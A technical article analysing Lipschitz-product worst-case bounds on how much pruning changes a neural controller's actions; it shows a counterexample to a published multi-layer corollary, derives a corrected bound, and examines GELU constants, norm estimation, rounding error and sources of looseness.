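# Worst-case guarantees for pruned neural-network controllers: how loose Lipschitz-product bounds are and when they help

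## What does a worst-case certificate for a pruned controller promise?

A neural-network controller is a program that reads measurements of a machine's state, such as the tilt of a drone or the speed of a cart, and computes the next command to the motors. Engineers often shrink such a network before installing it by pruning, which sets many of its weights (the learned numbers inside it) to zero. The pruned network needs less computation, but its commands no longer match the original's exactly. A worst-case certificate is a number, computed from the weights, that the difference between the two commands can never exceed. *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (Shamrai, 2025) gives such a certificate, which multiplies together the largest amplification each layer can produce. This product takes almost no time to compute, but its usefulness depends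 on how far it lies above the true difference and how much difference the machine can tolerate.

### Policies, and why engineers prune them

The function from observed state to action is called a policy. In a multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of neural network, the state s enters as a list of numbers, x₀ = s, and layer ℓ computes

x_ℓ = σ(W_ℓ x_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ).

The weight matrix W_ℓ forms weighted sums of the incoming numbers, the bias b_ℓ shifts them, and the activation σ transforms each result separately. Two common activations are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The last layer outputs the action, which consists of m numbers, one for each motor or other actuator.

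Controllers are pruned mostly to save memory. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) tends to work best with more weights than the task needs. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, mention policies with hidden layers of up to 512 × 512 units. A weight matrix of that size has 262,144 weights and takes up about a megabyte at four bytes each, while the microcontrollers they target have only kilobytes of memory. They avoid pruning by searching for tiny policies from the start, and their final networks take up 0.5 to 7.5 kB. One reason they give is that compressing a network after training voids any guarantee proved for the uncompressed one. The original proof does not cover the compressed network, but if the guarantee had some slack, a bound on how much compression changed the actions might be enough to extend it.

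Good test scores are a poor substitute for such a bound. In *Safety Aware Neural Pruning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023) set 95% of the weights to zero in a network that balances a pole on a cart. They required the pruned network to reach the reward threshold on average over 100 runs, but a search for failures then found 37 runs that broke the safety rules, including a limit on how far the cart may travel. Restoring a few weights corrected those 37 and left the network at 94.6% sparsity (the share of weights that are zero). The method repairs only the failures that testing finds, so an unknown number may remain.

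Setting weights to zero does not automatically make a network faster. *Lyapunov Stability-Aware Stackelberg Game for Low-Altitude Economy* (2026), a paper on drones, notes that scattered zeros are often hard to exploit on standard hardware, and removes whole structures from the network instead. The pattern of zeros makes no difference to a certificate in principle, because in both cases the pruned matrix is the original matrix plus a weight change δW.

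### How pruning methods choose the weights

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. It needs no data, but it relies on the assumption that small weights have small effects. That assumption fails when a small weight multiplies a large signal.

*Optimal Brain Damage*, by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, ranked weights by how much deleting each one would increase the error. The error surface is roughly flat at the end of training, so deleting a weight u raises the error by about hu²/2, where h is the curvature in that weight's direction. This estimate ignores interactions between weights to keep the calculation feasible. On a digit-recognition network with 2,578 parameters, the predicted rise in error agreed well with the measured rise for up to about 800 deletions, then diverged from it.

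In every problem that Hassibi and Stork examined in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, interactions between weights were strong enough to make the simpler method delete the wrong ones. Their own method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full matrix H of second derivatives. Deleting weight w_q then increases the error by an estimated w_q²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq), and the same calculation gives the correction to all the surviving weights that best compensates for the deletion.

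Inverting H for a whole modern network is infeasible, so *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) prunes one layer at a time. It chooses which weights to set to zero and adjusts the rest so that the layer's outputs on a sample of calibration inputs change as little as possible in squared error. On the language model OPT-175B, performance collapsed beyond 30% sparsity with magnitude pruning, while SparseGPT reached 60% with little loss. Researchers are still refining the approach, for instance in *ROSE* (2026).

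Shamrai presents the certificate as one for Optimal Brain Damage, but the paper's importance formula comes from Optimal Brain Surgeon. Shamrai's doctoral thesis, *Low-rank approximations, perturbation bounds, and their role in model compression* (2026), restates the bound and also derives the Surgeon formula under the Damage heading. The mix-up doesn't affect the bound, which depends on δW, not on the pruning rule that produced it.

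The corrections do affect δW, though, and can make it larger. Suppose a layer has two inputs that are equal on all the calibration data, with weights 1 and 0.5. Deleting the smaller weight alone gives δW = (0, −0.5), with length 0.5, and reduces the output by a third. Optimal Brain Surgeon also raises the other weight to 1.5, which leaves the output on the data unchanged but gives δW = (0.5, −0.5), with length about 0.71, and so a worse certificate. The certificate is right to be worse, because it covers the worst state anywhere in a set, while second-order pruning minimises an average over a sample. If the two inputs ever take opposite signs, the corrected layer's output is further from the original output than the uncorrected layer's is.

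### Measuring the change

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5 has spectral norm 3, because it stretches (1, 0) to (3, 0) and stretches no vector by a larger factor. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest K such that the output never moves more than K times as far as the input. For f(x) = max(0, 2x), it is 2, because shifting x by 0.1 shifts the output by at most 0.2. ReLU and tanh both have Lipschitz constant 1, so they never increase the distance between two inputs.

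The action deviation at state s is the straight-line distance ‖π(s) − π̂(s)‖₂ between the outputs of the original policy π and the pruned policy π̂. A certificate is a computed upper bound B on the action deviation that holds at every state in a stated set.

A controller with two weights illustrates the remaining terms. It pushes a cart with force a = 0.6θ + 0.05ω, where θ is the angle of the pole in radians, ω is its angular velocity in radians per second, and a = 1 is full force. Cao and colleagues keep the pole on their cart within 0.8 rad and 4 rad/s, and those limits can define the set of states. If pruning deletes the weight 0.05, the action deviation is 0.05|ω|, and its true maximum over the set is 0.2. Multiplying the size of the weight change, 0.05, by the greatest possible length of the state vector, √(0.8² + 4²) ≈ 4.08, gives a certificate of 0.204 without a search for the worst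 state.

This certificate is sound, meaning that it is not below the true maximum. Its looseness, the certificate divided by the true maximum, is 1.02. It is this tight only because the network has a single layer and almost all of the state vector's length lies along ω. A certificate of one million would also be sound here, but it would be vacuous, meaning that it is no smaller than a bound available without any analysis, such as the width of the range of allowed actions.

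### One state, every state, or most states

The word "bound" covers promises of very different strength, and the cart controller shows how far apart they can be.

At the single state where ω = 0.4, the action deviation is 0.02. A bound at one state is often easy to get, since one can run both networks there and compare, but it does not limit the deviation at the next state the machine visits. Checks on recorded data have the same limitation, however many records they include. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) rounds the weights of a small drone's network to eight-bit integers and, before flight, replays logged camera frames through the rounded network. Its actions matched the reference with a correlation of 1.00. This is a sensible test, but a correlation over logged frames does not limit the deviation on a frame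 outside the log.

The bound for the cart is 0.2 over every state in the set. Only a bound that holds over the whole set is worst-case, and it depends on the set. If ω could be arbitrarily large, so could the deviation, and no finite certificate would exist. Shamrai gives both a constant C_k(s) that depends on the state, where k is the pruned layer, and its largest value over all states, C_k,max. Shamrai suggests evaluating the tighter C_k(s) on a validation set or using C_k,max for worst-case guarantees. These options are not interchangeable, because evaluating C_k(s) on a thousand validation states gives bounds only at those states.

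If the pole turns faster than 1 rad/s only 1% of the time in normal operation, the deviation is at most 0.05 with probability 99%. This bound is a quarter of the uniform one, but it leaves out the remaining 1% and assumes that operation stays normal. If the 99% is estimated from a sample, the guarantee needs a second probability, because the sample may by chance contain too few fast rotations. The guarantee that Cao and colleagues give for their policies includes both probabilities. With confidence at least 1 − δ, a randomly drawn run breaks a safety limit or falls short on performance with probability at most ε. (This δ is unrelated to the weight change δW.) The guarantee applies to runs drawn from a stated distribution of starting states and disturbances, so it does not cover gusts outside that distribution.

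### Altered weights and altered observations

Pruning changes the network's weights while the state stays the same. Much of the literature on robust neural networks instead studies a fixed network whose input changes, through sensor noise or an adversary who tampers with the observations. The two analyses are easy to confuse because both use Lipschitz constants.

In the cart controller, a sensor error of length e can shift the original controller's action by at most 0.602e and the pruned controller's by at most 0.6e. Pruning made the controller slightly less sensitive to sensor error, but it also shifted the controller's actions by up to 0.2 even with perfect sensors.

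In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) bound the reward that a pruned policy loses under attack by the sum of three terms. The first is the shortfall the original policy already had without any attack, the second grows with the size of the weight change, and the third grows with the size of the attack on the observations. Pruning increases the second term and reduces the third.

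The title of Pedley and colleagues' paper needs careful reading, because their theorem concerns a bound on sensitivity and not sensitivity itself. They build the bound from matrix norms that cannot rise when entries are set to zero, but the spectral norm can. For example, a single linear layer with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of √2 ≈ 1.41. Deleting the −1 raises the spectral norm to about 1.62, so the pruned layer is more sensitive to its input, even though the theorem's bound falls from 2 to about 1.73. Pedley and colleagues do note that their worst-case bound can be loose in practice. Low sensitivity to observations is also no evidence that the pruned network still acts like the original, since a network with every weight at zero has no sensitivity at all.

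### When a certificate is small enough

Many controllers use a final tanh or clipping to limit each of the action's m components to the range from −1 to 1, and later software converts the result into newtons. The allowed actions form the box [−1, 1]^m, whose opposite corners differ by 2 in each component and are therefore √(4m) = 2√m apart. This is the largest distance between any two points in the box, so two policies can't differ by more, whatever their weights, and a certificate at or above 2√m is vacuous.

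The largest possible distance between two actions is 2 for the cart, where m = 1, and about 2.83 for the drone with the rounded weights, whose actions lie in [−1, 1]². For a quadrotor with four rotors it is 4. Cao and colleagues limit each rotor command to 15 N in either direction, which makes the distance 60 N in physical units. Certificates computed on the raw outputs still hold after clipping, because clipping two actions to the same box never moves them further apart.

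A certificate can pass this test and still guarantee very little. With four rotors, a certificate of 3 is not vacuous, because it rules out all four commands swinging from one extreme to the other at once. It still allows any one of them to do so, because that is a deviation of only 2.

The application determines how much network error is acceptable. Control engineers have a well-developed way of setting this limit for networks that imitate model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every time step and is often too slow for small hardware. They design the MPC to stay stable even when each command is off by up to some amount η, and treat the network's error as one such disturbance. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018) proves that the closed loop (controller and machine together) is stable if the network's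 error stays below η. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) trains toward a chosen error bound and includes sparsification. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) also makes the tolerated error a design parameter, set before the network exists.

A tolerance of this kind has to come from an analysis of the machine, because a number that looks small may still be too large. *Towards Efficient Robotic Manipulation Models with Self-Recursive Pruning* (2026) reports that small action deviations from pruning can accumulate as a robot arm carries out its task. More generally, *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that small approximation errors do not by themselves guarantee stability.

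Suppose such an analysis of the cart allowed an error of 0.1, or 1 N when full force is 10 N. The certificate of 0.204 is a tenth of the vacuous level and almost tight, but it exceeds this tolerance, and so does the true deviation, which reaches 0.2. If the tolerance were 0.25, the same certificate would show that the pruned controller is acceptable, while a certificate with looseness 2 would be too large to show this. The tolerance must also cover any error in the original network. If that network deviates from the MPC it imitates by up to e, the pruned one deviates by up to e + B, so the certificate B can be at most η − e.

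## How is the Lipschitz-product bound derived, and is it correct?

The certificate for the cart controller took a single multiplication because that network has only one layer. In a deeper network, changing one layer's weights changes the input to every later layer, so the calculation has to include those effects through to the output. Shamrai's theorem does this correctly for one pruned layer, provided the activation meets two conditions. The extension to several pruned layers is wrong, since a network with three small layers is a counterexample.

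### One pruned layer

Suppose pruning changes only layer k, from W_k to Ŵ_k = W_k + δW_k. We write ‖·‖ for the spectral norm of a matrix or the Euclidean length of a vector.

Both networks receive the same state s, and their layers 1 to k−1 are identical, so layer k receives the same vector x_{k−1} in both. The bias b_k is also the same and cancels, so the weighted sums in layer k differ by δW_k x_{k−1}. By the definition of the spectral norm, this difference has norm at most ‖δW_k‖ · ‖x_{k−1}‖.

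The difference then travels to the output. An activation with Lipschitz constant 1 cannot increase it, and multiplying by W_ℓ increases it by a factor of at most ‖W_ℓ‖. The biases of the later layers cancel as b_k did. At the output, the difference is therefore at most

‖δW_k‖ · ‖x_{k−1}‖ · ‖W_{k+1}‖ · … · ‖W_L‖,

where L is the number of layers.

It remains to limit the length of x_{k−1}. If the activation also maps zero to zero, it cannot lengthen a vector, so each layer's output is at most ‖W_j‖ times as long as its input, plus the length of the bias. Starting from a limit R on the length of the state, this gives a limit r_j on the output of each layer j:

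r_0 = R,  r_j = ‖W_j‖ r_{j−1} + ‖b_j‖.

The certificate is

B = C_k ‖δW_k‖, with C_k = r_{k−1} · ‖W_{k+1}‖ · … · ‖W_L‖.

Shamrai writes out the recursion in full, for a single state s:

C_k(s) = ‖s‖ ∏_{ℓ≠k} ‖W_ℓ‖ + Σ_{i<k} ‖b_i‖ ∏_{ℓ>i, ℓ≠k} ‖W_ℓ‖.

The first term accounts for the state passing through every layer except the pruned one. Each term in the sum does the same for a bias added before layer k.

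For example, suppose the cart's controller has three layers whose matrices have spectral norms 2, 3 and 1.5, and its first bias has length 0.5. The state vector's length is still at most 4.08. If pruning changes the second layer by ‖δW_2‖ = 0.1, the signal entering that layer has length at most 2 × 4.08 + 0.5 = 8.66, so C_2 = 8.66 × 1.5 ≈ 13 and the certificate is about 1.3. The second layer's own norm, 3, does not affect the certificate. The certificate is below the vacuous level of 2 but 13 times the tolerance of 0.1.

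C_k depends only on the original network and the range of states, so an engineer can compute it before pruning and use η/C_k as a budget. Any change with ‖δW_k‖ ≤ η/C_k keeps the action deviation within the tolerance η. In the example, the budget for the second layer is 0.1/13 ≈ 0.0077. Shamrai writes in the abstract that a single forward pass (one run of the network on s) gives the constant, but the formula needs only the length of s. A forward pass would give the actual length of x_{k−1} for that one state, which can be much smaller than r_{k−1}.

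The paper calls the bound tight, which is true in the sense that every inequality in the derivation becomes an equality when each layer has a single unit and all the weights, biases and inputs are positive. Therefore, no smaller formula built from the same norms can be sound for all networks. This does not show that the bound is close to the true deviation for a typical controller, and neither the paper nor Shamrai's thesis tests the bound numerically on any network. The thesis lists the conservativeness of the bounds as a limitation but does not quantify it.

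### Several pruned layers

Pruning usually changes every layer. For this case, Shamrai's corollary adds up the single-layer bounds:

Σ_{k∈S} C_k(s) ‖δW_k‖,

where S is the set of pruned layers and every C_k comes from the norms of the original network. The proof prunes the layers one at a time, starting nearest the input, and applies the theorem at each step. The total deviation cannot exceed the sum of the deviations at the separate steps, so the plan is sound. The mistake is in the constants. At the second step, an earlier layer has already changed, and the theorem requires that layer's new norm. The proof uses the old one.

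The corollary's bound fails for a network with two layers of one weight each. Let both weights and the input be 1, so the output is 1. Raising both weights to 1.5 changes the output to 2.25, a deviation of 1.25, but the bound is only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The missing 0.25 is the product of the two weight changes, which arises because the second layer's change acts on a signal that the first layer's change has already enlarged.

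Second-order pruning can raise weights in this way. In the earlier Optimal Brain Surgeon example, the weights went from (1, 0.5) to (1.5, 0), which increased the layer's norm from 1.12 to 1.5.

Setting weights to zero without compensation can also raise a norm, as the earlier matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) showed. An input with two equal entries produces a large first output and a second output of zero, and an input with opposite entries does the reverse, so the two outputs are never both at their largest. When the −1 is replaced with zero, the input (0.85, 0.53) makes both outputs fairly large, so the norm rises from √2 to (1 + √5)/2.

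This matrix is the smallest Sylvester–Hadamard matrix. Each larger one consists of four copies of the previous matrix arranged in a square, with the signs of the bottom-right copy reversed. Three doublings give a 16 × 16 matrix in which every entry is 1 or −1 and all the rows are perpendicular to each other. This 16 × 16 matrix multiplies the length of every vector by 4, so its spectral norm is 4.

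Now take a network of three ReLU layers without biases, each with this 16 × 16 matrix as its weights, and prune every −1. That removes 120 of the 256 weights in each layer, or 47%. As input, take the vector whose 16 entries are all 0.25, which has length 1. The first row of the matrix contains only 1s, while each of the others contains eight 1s and eight −1s. The outputs of the layers are:

| Layer | Original network | Pruned network |
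|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0, …, 0) | (4, 2, …, 2) |
| 2 | (4, 4, …, 4) | (34, 18, …, 18) |
| 3 | (64, 0, …, 0) | (304, 160, …, 160) |

We can check an entry in the pruned column as follows. The first row still has sixteen 1s, and each other row has eight, one of which is in the first column. In the second layer, the first output is therefore 4 + 15 × 2 = 34, and each of the others is 4 + 7 × 2 = 18. The final outputs differ by (240, 160, …, 160), so the action deviation is √(240² + 15 × 160²) ≈ 664.5.

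δW has a 1 wherever the original matrix had a −1. Its first row and first column are all zeros, and every other row and column contains eight 1s, so its spectral norm is 8. Each constant C_k is 4 × 4 = 16. The corollary therefore allows a deviation of at most 3 × 8 × 16 = 384, but the true deviation is 1.73 times as large.

The corollary fails because pruning removes the cancellation between positive and negative weights that the original network relies on. The corollary assumes that the signal entering the third layer has length at most 16, but in the pruned network its length is about 77.6.

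The violation grows with the size of the matrix. The last column of this table gives a corrected certificate, which the next subsection derives.

| Matrix size | Corollary | True deviation at this input | Corrected certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 24 | 15.1 | 33.9 |
| 8 × 8 | 96 | 98.1 | 179.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 384 | 664.5 | 1,046.3 |
| 32 × 32 | 1,536 | 4,747 | 6,639 |

Magnitude pruning would delete exactly the negative weights if they were −0.999 instead of −1, and the corollary would still fail by nearly the same margin. Trained weights are unlikely to be this regular, but a worst-case certificate has to cover unlikely cases too. *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) uses the same pattern, a mask that keeps only the positive weights, to illustrate how much pruning can change a spectral norm. Its own algorithm is unlikely to produce such a pattern,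 but its proofs still avoid relying on the norms of pruned matrices. They instead limit the length of the pruned network's signals directly, by projecting them onto a ball.

### Repairing the corollary

The proof needs only one change, which is to use the norms that the network actually has at each step. When the proof reaches layer k, the layers before it are already pruned and the layers after it are not. The limit on the incoming signal therefore uses pruned norms:

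r̂_0 = R,  r̂_j = ‖Ŵ_j‖ r̂_{j−1} + ‖b_j‖,

and the repaired certificate is

B = Σ_{k∈S} ‖δW_k‖ · r̂_{k−1} · ‖W_{k+1}‖ · … · ‖W_L‖.

If the compression also changes a bias by δb_k, the certificate needs a further term, ‖δb_k‖ · ‖W_{k+1}‖ · … · ‖W_L‖.

For the 16 × 16 network, the repair requires the norm of the pruned matrix, which is symmetric and has no negative entries. The vector it stretches most therefore has no negative entries either, and by the symmetry of the pattern it has the form (a, b, …, b). The matrix maps this vector to (a + 15b, a + 7b, …, a + 7b). Setting the result equal to λ(a, b, …, b) gives λ² − 8λ − 8 = 0, so the norm is λ = 4 + 2√6 ≈ 8.90, more than double its value before pruning. The three terms of the certificate are 8 × 4 × 4 = 128, 8 × 8.90 × 4 ≈ 285 and 8 × 8.90² ≈ 634, which add up to about 1,046. This total is above the true deviation at the chosen input, as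 a valid bound must be.

Reversing the pruning order in the proof gives a second valid certificate, which uses the original norms for layers before layer k and the pruned norms for layers after it. An engineer can compute both certificates and use the smaller one.

The repair can also lower the certificate, because pruning often reduces a layer's norm. In a large matrix of independent Gaussian weights, deleting the 90% closest to zero leaves a matrix with about 66% of the original norm, while δW has about 75% of the original norm. For three such layers without biases, the corollary gives 2.25 times the product of R and the original norms, and the repaired certificate gives about 1.57 times that product. If pruning raises no layer's norm, the corollary's value is sound, but it is never smaller than the repaired one.

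The cost of the repair is that it needs the pruned weights, so it cannot set a budget in advance. A budget can use the inequality ‖Ŵ_ℓ‖ ≤ ‖W_ℓ‖ + ‖δW_ℓ‖ instead. Write ρ_ℓ = ‖δW_ℓ‖/‖W_ℓ‖ for the relative change in layer ℓ. Without biases, the sum then simplifies to

R ‖W_1‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ · [(1 + ρ_1) · … · (1 + ρ_L) − 1].

The corollary replaces the square bracket with the sum ρ_1 + … + ρ_L. With three layers and a relative change of 10% in each, the bracket is 0.331 and the sum is 0.3, so the error is minor. At 75%, the bracket is 4.36 and the sum is 2.25. The corollary is therefore a good approximation for light pruning but not a guarantee, and it is least reliable at the high sparsities engineers want.

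A correct bound for changes in many layers already existed when Shamrai's paper appeared. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, needed one to study how well networks generalise to new data. For a ReLU network with d layers and no biases, they bound the change in the output by

e R ‖W_1‖ · … · ‖W_d‖ · (ρ_1 + … + ρ_d),

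provided that no ρ_ℓ exceeds 1/d. Apart from the factor e ≈ 2.72 and the condition on ρ_ℓ, this is the corollary's formula. The extra factor covers the possible growth of the norms, because (1 + 1/d)^d is always below e. With three layers, the condition limits each relative change to a third. Deleting half of the weights in a large Gaussian matrix by magnitude meets it, with a relative change of about 0.27, but deleting 90% does not. In the 16 × 16 example the relative change is 2, so the lemma does not apply.

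The error also affects the later part of Shamrai's thesis, which uses the same sum to bound lost reward when several layers are pruned.

### Activations steeper than one

The derivation assumes that the activation's slope never exceeds 1 and that the activation maps zero to zero. Shamrai lists five activations as having both properties, and the thesis repeats the list, but one of the five, GELU, does not meet the slope condition. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU that multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Its slope is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the standard normal density, and this peaks at x = √2, where it equals 0.92135 + 0.20755 = 1.1289.

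A single GELU unit is a counterexample to the theorem. With a weight of 0.2, a bias of 1.3 and an input of 1, its output is GELU(1.5) ≈ 1.3998. Pruning the weight changes the output to GELU(1.3) ≈ 1.1742, a deviation of 0.2256, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.2.

Published values for GELU's Lipschitz constant disagree, and several are too low:

- *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) finds the right location for the peak but gives a slope of 1.084 there, and *Universal Smoothness via Bernstein Polynomials* (2026) uses the same number.
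- *LipsFormer* (2023) gives 1.0998, which is the constant of a common approximation to GELU and not of GELU itself.
- *CertViT* (2023) reads 1.12 off a graph.
- *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives about 1.13, which is correct and errs on the safe side.

Overestimating a Lipschitz constant only makes a certificate looser, but underestimating it even slightly makes the certificate unsound. The same review notes that earlier work overestimated the sigmoid function's constant as 1, when it is 1/4.

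The theorem is easy to correct for GELU. Since Φ(x) is never above 1, GELU never lengthens a vector, so the limits r_j don't change. But the difference between two signals can grow by a factor of up to 1.13 at each GELU layer from the pruned one to the output. If all three layers of a network use GELU and pruning changes the first, the certificate is multiplied by 1.13³ ≈ 1.44. Swish, which multiplies x by a sigmoid, needs the same correction, with a constant of about 1.1.

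Shamrai's list of activations also includes ELU, but with the wrong formula. The paper defines it as the larger of x and α(eˣ − 1), which grows exponentially for large x and so has no Lipschitz constant. The standard definition uses the exponential only for negative inputs and meets both conditions when 0 < α ≤ 1.

Some activations, such as softplus, log(1 + eˣ), fail the second condition. Softplus has a slope below 1 but equals 0.69 at zero, so a layer of n softplus units can output a vector of length 0.69√n from a zero input. The recursion for r_j must add this amount at every such layer. Tanh meets both conditions, so the theorem covers the many controllers that use it.

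### Computing the norms safely

A correct formula still gives a false certificate if the norms used in it are too small. Spectral norms are usually estimated by power iteration, which starts from a random vector v, repeatedly multiplies it by WᵀW, and computes the stretch ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. The vector gradually turns towards the direction of greatest stretch. Because the spectral norm is the maximum stretch over all vectors, the estimate approaches it from below, and stopping early gives an underestimate. If each of four norms in a product is 1% too low, the certificate is about 4% too low.

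Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) also point out in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that the method may never converge if the starting vector is perpendicular to the direction the matrix stretches most. For the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.5, starting from (0, 1) gives 0.5 at every step instead of 3.

A simple upper bound on a weight matrix's spectral norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is always sound but often much too large. Murray (2026) found in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that such closed-form bounds were 4 to 16 times too large for each hidden layer in classifiers with five to twelve hidden layers. This made the product over the layers 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times too large.

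*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) introduced Gram iteration, which tightens the Frobenius norm's upper bound on the spectral norm. Each step replaces the matrix W by WᵀW, which squares the spectral norm. After t steps, the method computes the Frobenius norm and takes the square root t times to undo the squaring. The diagonal matrix above has a spectral norm of 3 and a Frobenius norm of 3.0414. One step gives 3.0006, and two give 3.0000002. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) proves that the method gives an upper bound for any matrix and converges quadratically, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step.

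Rounding and programming errors can undermine even this method. Tobler and colleagues examined a certifier by Leino and colleagues that multiplies layer norms to check whether small changes to an image can alter a network's classification of it. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This leaves the network's function essentially unchanged, but a bug in the power iteration made the computed Lipschitz constants far too small. The certifier reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust to changes of size 1.58, but an attack changed the network's classification of 8,682 of the images it had certified. Rounding alone also produced Lipschitz constants of exactly zero for networks with very small weights.

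Tobler and colleagues' own certifier uses Gram iteration in exact fractions. It adds the error from each truncation to the bound, and a program verifier has checked the code. The exact arithmetic takes tens of hours for the first layer of their largest network. Murray runs the main computation in ordinary double precision and adds a proven limit on its rounding error. This takes 19.5 seconds for the whole network and agrees with the exact method to within 4 parts in 10¹¹ for each layer. Most controllers are much smaller, so computing time is no reason to rely on an underestimate.

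### Rounding inside the controller

The theorem assumes exact real arithmetic, but the controller on the machine rounds every operation. Rounding can make the outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are, so the rounded network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray tested whether Lipschitz certificates are loose enough to cover this error. For three normally trained image classifiers, they were at any practical scale, and the only false certificates concerned image changes smaller than about two millionths. Murray then added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of one classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. The Lipschitz constants stayed the same, but the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The exact-arithmetic certifier approved 9,549 test images, and a search found counterexamples for 24 of them.

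A pruning certificate has the same limitation. The biases of the pruned layer and all later layers cancel in the derivation, so the certificate does not depend on them, even though large biases increase the rounding errors of both networks.

Murray's remedy carries over. It limits the distance D_ℓ between the exact and rounded outputs of each layer by a recursion of the form

D_ℓ = α_ℓ D_{ℓ−1} + β_ℓ.

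Here α_ℓ is slightly larger than ‖W_ℓ‖ and carries forward the error from earlier layers, while β_ℓ accounts for the new rounding error in layer ℓ and grows with the bound r_{ℓ−1} on the layer's input. Running the recursion once for the original network and once for the pruned one gives two error bounds, D and D̂. The actions the two programs compute then differ by at most B + D + D̂. The theory covers ReLU but not tanh, because computing tanh introduces its own rounding errors.

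In 32-bit arithmetic, the extra terms are usually small. The rounding error in a sum of 512 products is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁵ times the sum of the products' absolute values. In 16-bit arithmetic, that factor is about 0.28, and Murray's method could not certify any image at that precision.

Controllers on small hardware often use eight-bit integers, which Murray's analysis does not cover. The repaired formula can still account for rounding the stored weights if an engineer includes that change in δW together with the pruning. Rounding the signals between layers needs a separate error term at each layer, because it does not change the weights.

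## Where does the looseness come from, and how large is it?

A sound certificate can lie far above the true maximum because each step of the derivation replaces an exact quantity with an upper bound. For one pruned layer, the looseness is exactly the product of four factors, which an engineer can examine separately. In networks with random weights, each extra layer almost triples the ratio of the certificate to the deviation at a typical state. This ratio overstates the looseness, since the deviation is larger at the worst state, but theory for random networks suggests that most of the growth is true looseness. The bound on the input can add another factor of ten, and it is often the easiest to reduce.

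### Splitting the looseness into factors

Let Δ(s) be the action deviation at state s, let x be the vector that enters the pruned layer k at that state, and let P be the product of the later layers' norms. The certificate is B = P · ‖δW_k‖ · r_{k−1}. Also let r_{k−1}(s) be the value that the recursion gives if it starts from the length of s instead of from the limit R. Then B/Δ(s) is the product of four ratios:

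| Factor | Formula | Equals 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | P ‖δW_k x‖ / Δ(s) | the later layers stretch the error by their full norms |
| Alignment | ‖δW_k‖ ‖x‖ / ‖δW_k x‖ | x points in the direction that δW_k stretches most |
| Activation size | r_{k−1}(s) / ‖x‖ | x is as long as the recursion allows for this state |
| Input range | r_{k−1} / r_{k−1}(s) | the state has the greatest length allowed, R |

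Multiplying the formulas cancels everything except B/Δ(s). Each factor is at least 1 because it divides an upper bound by the quantity it bounds. At the worst state in the set, the product equals the looseness.

Pruning several layers adds further slack. The total deviation is a sum of vectors, one for each pruned layer, but the certificate adds their lengths as if they all pointed the same way. If three contributions have equal length and are at right angles to each other, their sum is √3 times as long as one of them. The certificate uses 3 times that length, which is 1.73 times too large. This is minor next to the other factors, but contributions can also cancel completely. For example, if two layers have one weight each, both equal to 1, and the input is between 0 and 1, changing the weights to 0.5 and 2 leaves the output unchanged, yet the repaired certificate is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A sum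 of norms therefore doesn't capture the benefit of adjusting later layers to make up for errors in earlier ones.

### A controller small enough to check by hand

Consider a controller with two inputs between −1 and 1, two ReLU units and one output:

a = max(0, s₁ + 0.1s₂) + max(0, s₂).

The first weight matrix has rows (1, 0.1) and (0, 1), and the output weights are (1, 1). Deleting the 0.1 changes only the first term, by at most 0.1|s₂|, so the true maximum deviation is 0.1, reached for example at s = (0, 1). The certificate multiplies ‖δW‖ = 0.1 by the output layer's norm, √2, and by the greatest length of the state, also √2. The resulting bound is 0.2, so the looseness is 2.

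One factor of √2 comes from the output layer, which stretches an error by √2 only if the error is spread equally over both hidden units. Here the error is confined to one of them. The other √2 comes from the input norm, which allows for both inputs being at their limits, although only s₂ passes through the deleted weight. At the worst state (0, 1), this second factor arises because the input's norm is below the maximum. At (1, 1), which is equally bad, the norm is at its maximum but the input is poorly aligned with the deleted weight. The product of the factors is the same at both states.

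The same two effects are much larger in a network of realistic size. Walker2d and HalfCheetah, two of the simulated robots on which Pedley and colleagues tested pruning, each give the controller 17 measurements. If we again delete a single weight of 0.1, this time from a network with 17 inputs between −1 and 1, 256 hidden units and output weights of 1, the deviation still cannot exceed 0.1, but the certificate is 0.1 × √17 × √256 ≈ 6.6. The looseness is √(17 · 256), or about 66.

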